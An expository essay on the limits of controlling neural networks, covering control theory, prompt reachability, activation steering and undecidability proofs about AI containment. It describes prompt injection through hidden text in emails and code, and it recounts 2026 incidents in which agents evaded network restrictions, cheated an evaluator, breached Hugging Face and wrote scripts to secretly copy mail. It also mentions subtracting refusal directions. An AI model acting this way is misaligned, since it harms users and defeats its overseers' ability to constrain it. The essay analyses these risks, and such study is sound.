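# Can deep neural networks be controlled by design? The theoretical limits and the evidence

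## What does it mean to control a neural network?

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts. Such networks recognise faces, translate text and help to drive cars, and the largest of them, language models, answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Engineers choose a network's size, data and training procedure, but they do not specify what the finished network will do with a given input. This raises the problem of control, which is whether people can make the network do what they want, keep it from doing what they forbid, and switch it off. Control by design is more demanding, because people must secure all this through how they build and train the network, without having to correct it afterwards.

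### From weights to agents

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a sentence coded as numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums, such as replacing every negative result with zero. In symbols, a layer computes $h = \varphi(Wx + b)$, where $x$ is the incoming list, $W$ and $b$ hold the weights and $\varphi$ is the function applied to the sums. The result goes to the next layer, and a network with many layers is called deep. Each step is simple arithmetic, and the difficulty comes from the number of steps, since a large language model has many billions of weights.

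Training sets those weights by gradient descent. The programmer picks a measure of error, and the procedure works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For example, a network might have a single weight $w$, multiply its input by $w$, and be trained on one example in which the input 2 should give the output 6. If $w$ starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is $2(2-6)\cdot 2 = -16$, so with a step size of 0.05 the weight moves from 1 to 1.8, and the error falls to 5.76. After more steps the weight settles at 3, a value the programmer never entered.

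Real training does this to all the weights at once, using random batches of examples, which make the steps noisy. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, writes the process as $w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t$. The new weights are the old ones minus an update $u_t$ that the training procedure applies, plus noise $\xi_t$ from the random choice of examples. An engineer can choose how the updates are produced. The updates change the weights, and the weights determine the behaviour, so the engineer influences behaviour indirectly.

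A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A surrounding program draws a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training on vast amounts of human writing raises the probability of continuations that are likely in such writing, which are not necessarily true. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, points out in its *Preliminary Report* that fluent text is easier to produce than factual text.

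Post-training then turns this general predictor into an assistant with the habits its developers want. In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers, and further training shifts the weights towards producing the kind they prefer. In another method, Constitutional AI, an AI model makes many of these comparisons instead, using a list of written principles. The principles are in plain English, but they affect the assistant only through its weights, and no line of the finished program contains them. By contrast, if a programmer writes a rule in an ordinary mail program to block attachments above a certain size, anyone with access to the code can find the rule, read it and change it.

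A language model becomes the core of an agent when software connects it to tools. The software scans the model's output for requests in an agreed format, such as to open a web page or run a command, carries them out and adds the results to the model's next input. This loop can run for hours. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* lists emailing, browsing the web and writing code among the things agents do with little human intervention. Agents are useful mostly because they can pursue a user's goal without anyone specifying the steps.

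Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a July 2026 essay, describes a further stage in which companies train models on coding, hacking and games, and argues that this stage gives models goals based on success at the task. Whether "goal" is the right word for what ends up in the weights is debatable, but the mechanism is less so. This kind of training strengthens whatever led to a high score, including shortcuts that nobody thought to rule out.

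### To steer, to constrain, to shut down

Steering a neural network means choosing an input, or a change inside the network, that produces a desired behaviour, and one input that works is enough. For example, the owner of an assistant that reads and answers email can steer it by asking it to move a dentist's appointment to Friday, and the assistant then writes to the dentist.

Constraining the assistant means ensuring that no permitted input causes a forbidden behaviour. Suppose the assistant must never send bank statements to strangers. A stranger sends the owner a message that includes an instruction to forward the latest statement, hidden below the signature in white text on a white background. The network receives the owner's request and the stranger's message as one stream of text. Developers can mark which part came from whom and train the model to treat the parts differently, but this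 is also a learned habit, stored in the weights. If the assistant forwards the statement, it breaks the constraint because it responds readily to text, which is also what makes it easy to steer.

This happens with real products. In its *Preliminary Report*, the panel cites a success rate of up to 84% for attacks on popular coding agents, which people use every day because they follow instructions well. The attackers planted instructions in documentation or code that the agents read, and the agents then ran harmful commands. The 84% figure is the highest rate, not the average, and a mail assistant may do better or worse than a coding agent.

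Control separately requires a stop signal that works from every state the system can reach. Suppose the owner of the mail assistant presses stop and the program ends. If the assistant has earlier set up a forwarding rule on the mail server, the server will keep sending out copies of the owner's mail. An agent's state includes the files, scheduled jobs, passwords and running programs it has left elsewhere, and a stop button that ends only the original program covers a small part of that state. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that agents free to write and run their own code can override human control even where their makers have defined constraints. The ability to write code enlarges the reachable set, meaning all the outputs or states that some allowed input can bring about from a given start, and the constraints and the stop signal must both work across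 that whole set.

The demands can also conflict. A mail assistant that never sends anything will never leak a bank statement and is easy to stop, but it is useless. Tightening one constraint may also have odd effects elsewhere, because developers adjust all of a model's habits through the same weights. The Hindustan Times reported in November 2026 that an agent of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had generated scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient after a reset of its context, the text it was working from. The agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspected, but said it was not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist hidden instructions, such as those in white letters. One case with a tentative explanation proves little about how often such side effects occur or what causes them.

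### Usually, with a stated probability, or in every case

The claim "this assistant does not leak bank statements" can mean that it usually doesn't leak them, that the probability of a leak is at most some stated value, or that it never leaks them, whatever message it receives. Perrier makes a similar distinction between expected outcomes, high-probability bounds and absolute guarantees.

Testing supports the weakest of these claims directly, and with some statistics it supports a claim about probability. If testers send the assistant 3,000 messages and see no leak, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one in a thousand. That calculation assumes that the test messages are a random sample of the messages the assistant will receive in use. An attacker breaks this assumption by looking for a message that works and sending it repeatedly. So does a model that behaves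 differently when its input looks like a test, which the panel calls evaluation awareness and lists among the obstacles to measuring AI systems. Even a rate of one leak per thousand messages would produce 50,000 leaks a day if a million owners each received fifty messages daily.

A worst-case guarantee is a claim that holds for every input in a stated set. Testing cannot establish one for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different messages of just 100 tokens. That would require verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets a specification. The specification is also hard to write, because it has to settle questions such as whether a summary of the bank statement, or the balance alone, counts as the statement. A proof about an exact rule is useful only to the extent that the rule matches what the owner meant.

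Perrier thinks probability bounds may be the more practical aim for language models, because their output is already partly random. His paper proposes that AI researchers borrow these bounds from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats. Its worked example uses a simple linear formula to represent the link between weights and behaviour, so any guarantee would apply to a real network only as far as the formula matched it.

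Many disputes over whether AI is "controllable" depend on which of these claims the speakers have in mind. The panel writes that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". A company that reports that its agents follow instructions nearly all the time does not contradict this, because a high success rate is not a guarantee. The claims also require different evidence. One success is enough to show that a system can be steered towards a behaviour, but even a thousand successes cannot prove that it never does something, and one failure disproves it. People who mostly steer these systems and people who mostly attack them can therefore form opposite impressions of the same model.

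### Control by whom?

At least three parties have a claim to control the mail assistant. The designer trained the model and may want to rule out its use for fraud. The operator, perhaps the owner's employer, supplies the assistant and wants no client data to leave the firm. The user wants a letter sent. Each can steer the assistant and may want to limit how the others use it, so it can be firmly under the operator's control and hardly at all under the user's.

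How a company releases a model shifts this balance. The weights of a proprietary model stay on the developer's machines, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train it further. The panel rates outsiders' control as none for proprietary models and medium for open-weight models, rising to the maximum where the whole development process is open. The "none" presumably refers to control over the model itself, since any customer can steer a proprietary model through prompts. By contrast, the panel rates the developer's ability to prevent misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models and almost none for all the open kinds, because others can remove the safeguards by further training.

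Shutdown follows the same pattern. The developer of a proprietary model can cut off a criminal, or a whole country, by closing access. The developer of an open-weight model cannot, which may reassure a hospital that depends on the model but not a police force. More control for the user can mean less for the designer, so a claim that a system is "under control" is incomplete unless it specifies who controls it.

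### Loss of control

The UN panel's first thematic brief, published in September 2026, defines loss of control as a condition in which "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system", according to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (United Nations, 2026).

The three verbs match the demands to steer, to constrain and to shut down. But the definition leaves open whether "reliably" means usually or in every case, and if it means in every case, no current language model is under control. It also leaves open whether "humans" means the designer, the operator or the user. "Cannot direct, constrain or stop" most naturally describes a system that people can't control in any of the three ways, but it could also describe one that they can't control in at least one of them.

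The case behind the brief shows why the meaning of control matters. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* recounts how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. The constraints failed. OpenAI did stop the activity, but the Hindustan Times dates the intrusion into Hugging Face to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection of suspicious internal activity to 19 July, and a stop signal is of little use until someone knows to send it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, counts the episode as a loss of control that has already happened. The panel more cautiously treats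 it as a warning of one possible route to loss of control, and does not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss is. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the British parliament, likewise finds experts divided on when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk.

The panel also distinguishes two kinds of failure, in a passage that Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misreads a request, and a more competent system will do so less often. But when a system's actions work together towards a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, which researchers call misalignment, more competence can make matters worse. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first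 understood the breach mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" had driven it.

There are two competing explanations for such events. The first is that highly capable networks cannot be controlled by design, because training shapes behaviour without guaranteeing it and the remaining failures become more dangerous as capability grows. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends a strong form of this position, and Russell expresses the worry behind it by asking how people can "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves".

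The other position, the tool view, holds that AI is an instrument and that its risk lies mainly in how people build, deploy and use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this about AI in general, and two 2026 papers take a similar view of the Hugging Face breach. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) faults the UN panel for playing down a failure of corporate oversight. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that talk of rogue agents draws investigators away from management's decisions.

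## How far can a network be steered through its inputs and its internal activity?

Steering depends on whether any input produces the wanted behaviour. Engineers studied this problem in aircraft and power stations decades before language models existed, and they have a complete answer for one simple class of systems.

### Kalman's test

A linear system moves in steps according to

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t).$$

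The state $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and $u$ is the input that an operator chooses at each step, here a single number. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes by itself, and $B$ describes how the input affects it. The system is controllable if the operator can take it from any state to any other in a finite number of steps. The engineer Rudolf Kalman showed around 1960 that this is possible exactly when the matrix $[B, AB, \dots, A^{n-1}B]$ has rank $n$, which means that $n$ of its columns are linearly independent. Controllability can therefore be checked from $A$ and $B$ without trying out inputs.

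The reason is easiest to see when the system starts at zero. After one step the state is $Bu(0)$, after two it is $ABu(0) + Bu(1)$, and after $n$ steps it is a sum of the matrix's columns, each multiplied by an input the operator chose. If the columns cover all $n$ directions, the operator can choose inputs that produce any given state. Otherwise, more steps don't help, because $A^n$ and all higher powers of $A$ are combinations of the lower ones. A nonzero starting state only adds a known term that the inputs can offset.

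Take $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$, so that without input $x_1$ keeps its value and $x_2$ doubles at every step. With $B = (1, 1)$ the same input is added to both variables, and $AB = (1, 2)$. The test matrix is

$$[B, AB] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has determinant 1 and therefore rank 2, so the system passes. To get from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 5)$, the operator enters 2 and then 1. The first input moves the state to $(2, 2)$. In the next step the system turns this into $(2, 4)$ by itself, and the input of 1 brings it to $(3, 5)$. One input can steer both variables because they respond at different rates.

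With $B = (1, 0)$, the input reaches only $x_1$. Since $AB = (1, 0)$ too, the columns $B$ and $AB$ are identical and the rank is 1. The operator can still put $x_1$ anywhere, but $x_2$ doubles at each step regardless of the input. If $x_2$ starts at 1, it reaches 1,024 after ten steps.

The test assumes that inputs can be of any size and that the system can pass through any state on the way to its target. It also works only for linear systems. A neural network applies a non-linear function in every layer, and no equally simple calculation on its weights shows which states its inputs can produce.

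### Prompts as control inputs

The terms of control theory also apply to language models, although the linear calculation does not. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the control input is the prompt, the text that a person adds. The weights determine what happens next, as $A$ and $B$ do in the linear case. The reachable set consists of the outputs that allowed prompts can produce from a given starting text. The controllable set consists of the outputs reachable from every starting text.

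Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, gave early formal definitions of controllability for language models. A language model that samples tokens with enough randomness can produce any string from any starting text, even if the probability is minute, so they called a model controllable only if a suitable prompt makes the target almost certain. They also restricted the targets to meaningful sentences, roughly those that someone could assemble from pieces of text on the internet, and treated sentences as having the same meaning if the model classes them as equivalent.

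Soatto and colleagues argued that, under these definitions, a well-trained chatbot is controllable. The argument assumes that, within the space of meanings, each output corresponds to one input and a user can find that input with high probability. They did not verify this assumption for any model, and noted that an exhaustive check would be trivial in theory but impossible in practice. They also rightly warned that if a chatbot is controllable, a skilled adversary can control it too.

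Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured reachability in actual models. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token, and searched for a short prompt that, when placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely continuation. They used a simple greedy search for prompts of up to three tokens and greedy coordinate gradient for prompts of four to ten. The second method, which other researchers had developed to make assistants produce objectionable content, uses the network's gradients to decide which tokens to swap. The models were Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, all small and old by today's standards.

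In a test on 5,000 passages, a prompt of at most ten tokens could make a language model output the token that really came next more than 97% of the time. For the 75 tokens that the model rated most likely, the success rate was at least 85%. With Falcon-7b, it was only 46% when the targets were drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, from the most likely token to the least likely. But among the targets that were reached, unlikely tokens needed prompts no longer than likely ones did. In some cases, four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely continuations into the most likely.

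These percentages are lower bounds, because a search may fail even when a token is reachable. They also concern one token at a time, and producing a chosen paragraph is harder than producing a chosen word. Still, the result shows that a model can be made to produce an output to which it initially gives a tiny probability, because that probability depends on the starting text, and adding a few tokens can change it greatly.

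Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what prompts can achieve, though only for self-attention, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. Suppose some tokens are fixed and the user controls $k$ others. At a given position, let $d$ be the length of the part of the fixed tokens' output that does not point in the target output's direction. The controlled tokens must cancel this part, but each can contribute at most $\gamma$, which depends on the weights and the fixed text. If $d > k\gamma$ at any position, no choice of the $k$ tokens reaches the target.

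The bound $k\gamma$ grows in proportion to $k$, so the theorem excludes fewer outputs as the prompt gets longer. The theorem covers a single attention layer, whereas a language model stacks dozens with other operations in between. In linear systems that fail Kalman's test, engineers can often separate the part they can steer from the part they can't, as with $x_1$ and $x_2$ above. Bhargava and colleagues left open whether anything similar is possible for a whole language model.

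### Measuring what ordinary requests can do

An optimised prompt is often gibberish that no user would type. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) used *GenCtrl*, a toolkit from Apple, to study how much of a desired range of outputs a user can reach through plain requests and feedback.

They describe a conversation as a dialogue process that starts with an initial text $x_0$. At each turn the user supplies an input $u$, the model returns a new text $x_t$, and a fixed measuring function $h$ converts that text into a value $y_t = h(x_t)$. In their main experiment, $y$ is a formality score between 0 and 1, assigned by a separate network. Over five turns, the user asks for a story with a certain formality score. If the score is off, the user replies that the story was too formal or too casual and gives both the requested score and the actual one.

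Nobody can write down the reachable set of such a system, but anyone can sample from it. The researchers divide the scale into $N$ bins and draw $m$ conversations with randomly chosen requests. If a bin receives at least a share $p$ of all outputs, the chance that every one of the $m$ samples misses it is at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing any such bin is then at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below a chosen risk $\delta$, it is enough that

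$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)},$$

provided that $m$ is also at least $N$. For formality, a tolerance of 0.1 gives ten bins. With $p$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05 the formula yields 104 samples. In a check on Gemma3-4B with 200 repetitions, the bound held, and about 40 samples would have been enough. The calculation uses no information about the network's weights or design, so it works for a model that the tester can only query from outside.

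Estimating the controllable set means repeating this from $k$ different starting texts and keeping only the bins that turned up every time. Cheng and colleagues tolerate a share $\alpha$ of starts that fail. A bin that fewer than $1-\alpha$ of all starts can reach survives $k$ rounds with a probability below $(1-\alpha)^k$, and from this they derive

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)},$$

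where $\epsilon$ caps the weight of wrongly included bins and $\delta_C$ is the risk of exceeding that cap. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and the other two at 0.05, this gives 57 starting texts. The risks add up, however. If each of the 57 reachable sets were right with only 95% confidence, the confidence in the whole result would be about 5%. The toolkit therefore sets much stricter values for the individual steps and chooses them so that the total number of samples stays as small as possible.

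The experiment used three small language models, with and without five worked examples in the first request. Without examples, no model covered the whole formality scale within five turns. The table gives the share of the target range that was controllable with examples.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story of a given formality | not all | all | all |
| Even or odd number, as asked | not all | all | not all |
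| String of 1 to 10 characters | under 80% | under 80% | 80% |
| Sentence with a given average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |

No model succeeded at every task, and success at one task poorly predicted success at another. Feedback did not reliably bring the models closer to the target. When the user asked Qwen3-4B for a formality of 96.31%, its first answer scored 99.72%. After each complaint, it slightly reworded its order to proceed to a designated location, and the next three scores were all above 99.6%.

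Image-generating models did worse. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, the best of them, FLUX-s, was off by a median of 3.5. The models also tended to put an object in the centre whatever position the prompt named. Two models could produce the full range of colour saturation, but users had little control over which value they got, because the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1.

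Cheng and colleagues conclude that models are seldom fully controllable even on simple tasks. This is a fair reading of their data, but it needs qualifying for model size. In the Qwen family, control improved steadily as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable than any of these. However, even the 14-billion model, when given no examples, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for pure guessing.

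The other qualification is that a bin counts as "unreachable" if fewer than 5% of the sampled requests led to it, so some requests may still lead to it. The researchers had checked by hand that some input could produce each end of the formality scale. They also note that their guarantees hold only for the chosen mix of requests, measuring function and starting texts. So these results don't contradict the high figures from Bhargava and colleagues, who counted an output as reachable if a determined search found even one prompt for it. Ordinary requests give patchy control, and the model may be able to produce many more outputs than those requests elicit.

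### Adding a vector to the network's activity

A prompt acts on the network from outside. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, a survey, list it alongside two more direct ways to influence a model's course: editing its weights and intervening in its activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it runs. The second of these, activation steering, leaves the weights as they are. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the activity $h$ with

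$$h' = h + av,$$

where $v$ is a fixed vector that represents a concept and the number $a$ sets the strength. A negative $a$ pushes the model away from the concept.

Researchers usually obtain $v$ by running the model on two sets of texts, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't, and subtracting the average activity on the second set from the average on the first. Suppose a layer had just two numbers, averaging $(3, 1)$ on German texts and $(1, 1)$ on English ones. The vector for German would be $(2, 0)$. With $a = 0.5$, an activity of $(1.2, 0.7)$ would become $(2.2, 0.7)$, and the later layers would continue as if the text had been more German. Real layers have thousands of numbers, and the method assumes that the network represents a concept approximately as one direction in the space of those numbers. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis.

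Persona vectors, a technique from 2025, apply this to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automatic procedure that needs only a plain-language description of a trait to produce the two groups of activity and compute the difference between them. Developers can add the resulting vector to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to suppress a trait that later training introduced by accident. They can also measure how far the activity lies along the vector, without changing it, as a warning sign of the trait.

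### How reliable it is, and what it costs

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic early comparison, had discouraging results. It took 500 concepts, built a vector for each from 144 example texts, and used it to steer Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights while they responded to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question scores 0.

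Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average. The difference-in-means vector scored 0.239, even though the researchers had picked the best strength for each concept beforehand. Prompting improved from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the vector barely improved. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains the vector on examples instead of just averaging, and it scored 0.543.

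The same difference-in-means vectors were excellent at detecting concepts. Given one text with the concept and one without, they ranked the right one higher about 94% of the time, slightly better than a language model that was asked directly. A direction can therefore track a concept accurately and still work poorly for changing what the model does with it. This matters for control because subtracting a direction that detects dishonesty, for example, may not make the model honest.

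Steering vectors may score poorly partly because of how researchers choose them. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into many separate features, scored even lower in AxBench, at 0.165. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that these features come close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute, when researchers use examples to select and label them. That is a large improvement, but LoRA scored 0.615 in AxBench, well short of prompting.

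A steering vector's effect also varies between inputs, which an average hides. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reviews tests in which a vector worked on average but did nothing on some inputs and had the opposite effect on others. To find out why, Braun examined 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Vectors worked more reliably when the pairs of examples all differed in roughly the same direction and when the two groups of examples were clearly separated along it. Where vectors were less reliable, Braun suggests, the model probably represents the behaviour in a curved or scattered way that a single straight direction can't capture.

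*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) confirmed the pattern on six newer models and 38 datasets. The squared distance between the two group averages, divided by the scatter within the groups, correlated with how well steering worked ($r = 0.76$). In artificial data built with a known true direction, this ratio also closely tracked how well the averaged vector matched that direction. A developer can therefore estimate in advance whether a vector is likely to work. However, the evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions in which steering only had to shift the preference between two given answers.

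Steering a network through its internal activity has side effects because concepts overlap in that activity, so a push along one direction also moves others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how 67 behaviours affect each other in three open-weight models and found that side effects were widespread and often lopsided. For example, strengthening one behaviour could amplify a second, while strengthening the second suppressed the first. However, the researchers could largely predict these effects before steering.

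Stronger steering makes the problem worse. In AxBench, every increase in $a$ lowered the instruction-following grade for every method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested steering against dishonesty and dismissiveness on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. One method stayed within about three points of the unsteered model on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, at every strength tested, while another collapsed at high strengths. The damage evidently depends a good deal on the technique, and careful engineering can limit it.

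Activation steering does not yet work better than a well-written instruction. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared current methods on two models and counted losses in language quality, ability, safety and reliability together. No method achieved a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) proposes a way to manage this trade-off. The developer decides how much ability the model may lose, uses pessimistic estimates to find the strongest effect within that limit, and then fixes the setting before testing it on new data. The result is a range of possible settings, each with some loss of ability.

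### Who gains from a large reachable set

To steer a network, a person needs its reachable set $R$ to contain at least one output that they want. To constrain it, the designer needs $R$ to contain nothing from $F$, the set of outputs that somebody wants to forbid. Adding an output to $R$ can make steering easier or constraining harder, but never the reverse. The mail assistant's owner and the stranger with the hidden instruction therefore benefit from the same responsiveness.

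Whoever chooses the input has an advantage, especially if they can search for one that works. An owner who types a single request gets the patchy control that Cheng and colleagues measured. An attacker with a copy of the model and some computing time can try thousands of prompts and needs only one to work. Testing a sample of requests gives the designer little protection. With two bins, safe and unsafe, the formula above requires about 3.7 million samples to detect an unsafe output that occurs in one in a million requests. Even then, an attacker's requests would not follow the same mix as the sample.

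Anyone can access the internal activity of an open-weight model, which further increases the risk of misuse. If a developer finds a direction that makes a model refuse more requests, someone else can subtract that direction to make it refuse fewer. Bhattarai and Alhanai warn that their measure could help malicious people identify the behaviours that are easiest to manipulate.

Keeping the activations private may not fully prevent this kind of steering. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) shows that a string of ordinary tokens at the end of a prompt can imitate the effect of a steering vector. The imitation was nearly perfect for answering in German and carried over to other models, but it was weaker for refusal. The tests covered only two concepts, with at most 60 prompts each, so it is too early to say how general the effect is.

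Soatto and colleagues hoped that designers could use the same mathematics defensively. The program that draws the tokens would steer the text away from a forbidden region before entering it, much as a robot plans a path around obstacles. This requires a workable description of the region, which is hard to provide for text. The alternative is to shrink the reachable set through training, but a theorem by Wolf and colleagues suggests that a long enough prompt can bring back anything that training has made unlikely but not impossible.

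Failing the Kalman test can help a designer, because it means an attacker cannot reach some states through the input. In the example with $B = (1, 0)$, if $x_2$ starts at 0, it stays at 0 whatever the input. However, the operator cannot use the input to change $x_2$ either, so if it starts at 1 by mistake, it will keep doubling and no input can correct it.

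## Can any general procedure guarantee that an AI is safe?

The ideal tool for constraining AI systems would be a program that can always correctly determine whether a given system is safe. Mathematicians proved in the twentieth century that no such program can exist. Several researchers have concluded from this that people could never fully control a sufficiently advanced AI, but that conclusion needs further assumptions.

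### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find a procedure that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

Suppose a procedure $H(P, x)$ could always correctly determine whether program $P$ halts on input $x$. A programmer could then write another program, $D$, that takes the text of a program $P$ and uses $H$ to check whether $P$ halts when given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, $D$ enters an endless loop. If the answer is no, $D$ stops. The programmer then runs $D$ on its own text. If $H$ outputs that $D$ halts, $D$ runs forever, and if $H$ outputs that $D$ runs forever, $D$ halts. Both outputs are wrong, so no such procedure can exist.

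In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare $H$ to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails as soon as one author looks up her own entry and does the opposite.

The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single procedure gives the correct answer in every case. Many cases are still easy, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends. Running a program also shows that it halts if it finishes, but a program that is still running after a year may finish later or run forever.

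### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. Behaviour here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Questions about a program's text are often easy to decide. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

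The proof shows that a procedure for checking behaviour could also be used to check whether programs halt. Suppose a procedure could tell whether any given program ever outputs the number 7. To find out whether a program $T$ halts on an input $I$, a programmer writes a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ and then outputs 7. The new program outputs 7 exactly when $T$ halts, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other behaviours if the last step is replaced with a program that has the behaviour in question. (If a program that never outputs anything already has the property, the programmer uses the opposite property.) Rice's theorem therefore also covers questions such as whether a program accepts only one password, or whether a mail assistant ever leaks a bank statement.

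### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. They made the problem easier by assuming a precise definition of harm. A perfect harm-checker, $\mathrm{Harm}(R, D)$, would determine whether a program $R$ harms humans when it receives $D$, a description of the state of the world. A controller could then block $R$ if it would cause harm and let it run otherwise.

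To show that this checker cannot exist, they constructed a program called HaltHarm. It runs an arbitrary program $T$ on an input $I$ in isolation and, once $T$ halts, runs a routine that harms humans. Because the isolated $T$ can't harm anyone itself, HaltHarm harms humans if and only if $T$ halts. A perfect harm-checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

A stranger could send the mail assistant a similar program, a script that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and forwards the owner's bank statement as soon as it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved or refuted it. Determining whether the script will ever forward the statement would therefore settle the conjecture. The undecidability proof shows that no single method can handle all such cases, which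 one hard example could not show by itself.

Alfonseca and colleagues extended the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and may receive any input from the world. Checking its behaviour is then at least as hard as checking that of all programs, so they concluded that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

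Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues have become more careful since their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which called containment impossible in principle. In the published version, they say this only of "total containment". They add that approximate methods may help, and that the best case is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful.

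### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that no single checker can be right about every program, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. For example, the Goldbach script becomes provably harmless if someone adds a line that stops it at one million, because mathematicians have already checked the conjecture for every even number well past that point.

People can sometimes answer particular cases of a question that no algorithm can answer in general. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss one example, the busy beaver problem. Among simple machines of a given size, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before halting. No algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every size. When the paper appeared, the five-state case was still open because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration,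 the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state machines and confirmed the existing champion, which halts after 47,176,870 steps. But this case took decades, even though the machines are far simpler than any AI, and one six-state machine runs for more than $10^{36534}$ steps.

A checker can also avoid letting harmful programs through by approving only programs it can prove safe and blocking everything else. It will block some harmless programs but needn't ever approve a harmful one, so the unavoidable errors could all be false alarms. Alfonseca and colleagues don't count this as containment, because their definition requires a control strategy to let harmless programs run too.

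Whether that is good enough depends on how many useful systems the checker would block. Engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those for train scheduling. But Alfonseca and colleagues think the checker would block the systems that matter, because a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty and climate change cannot be restricted in this way. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't establish this judgement about what useful machines need.

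Their proof also relies on isolation to make $T$ harmless, however complicated $T$ is. A designer can likewise withhold the means to do harm, for example by giving the mail assistant no way to send attachments. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that complete isolation would forgo the benefits of a superintelligence, and that any communication channel carries some risk because the machine might manipulate the people using it.

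### Finite networks and open-ended agents

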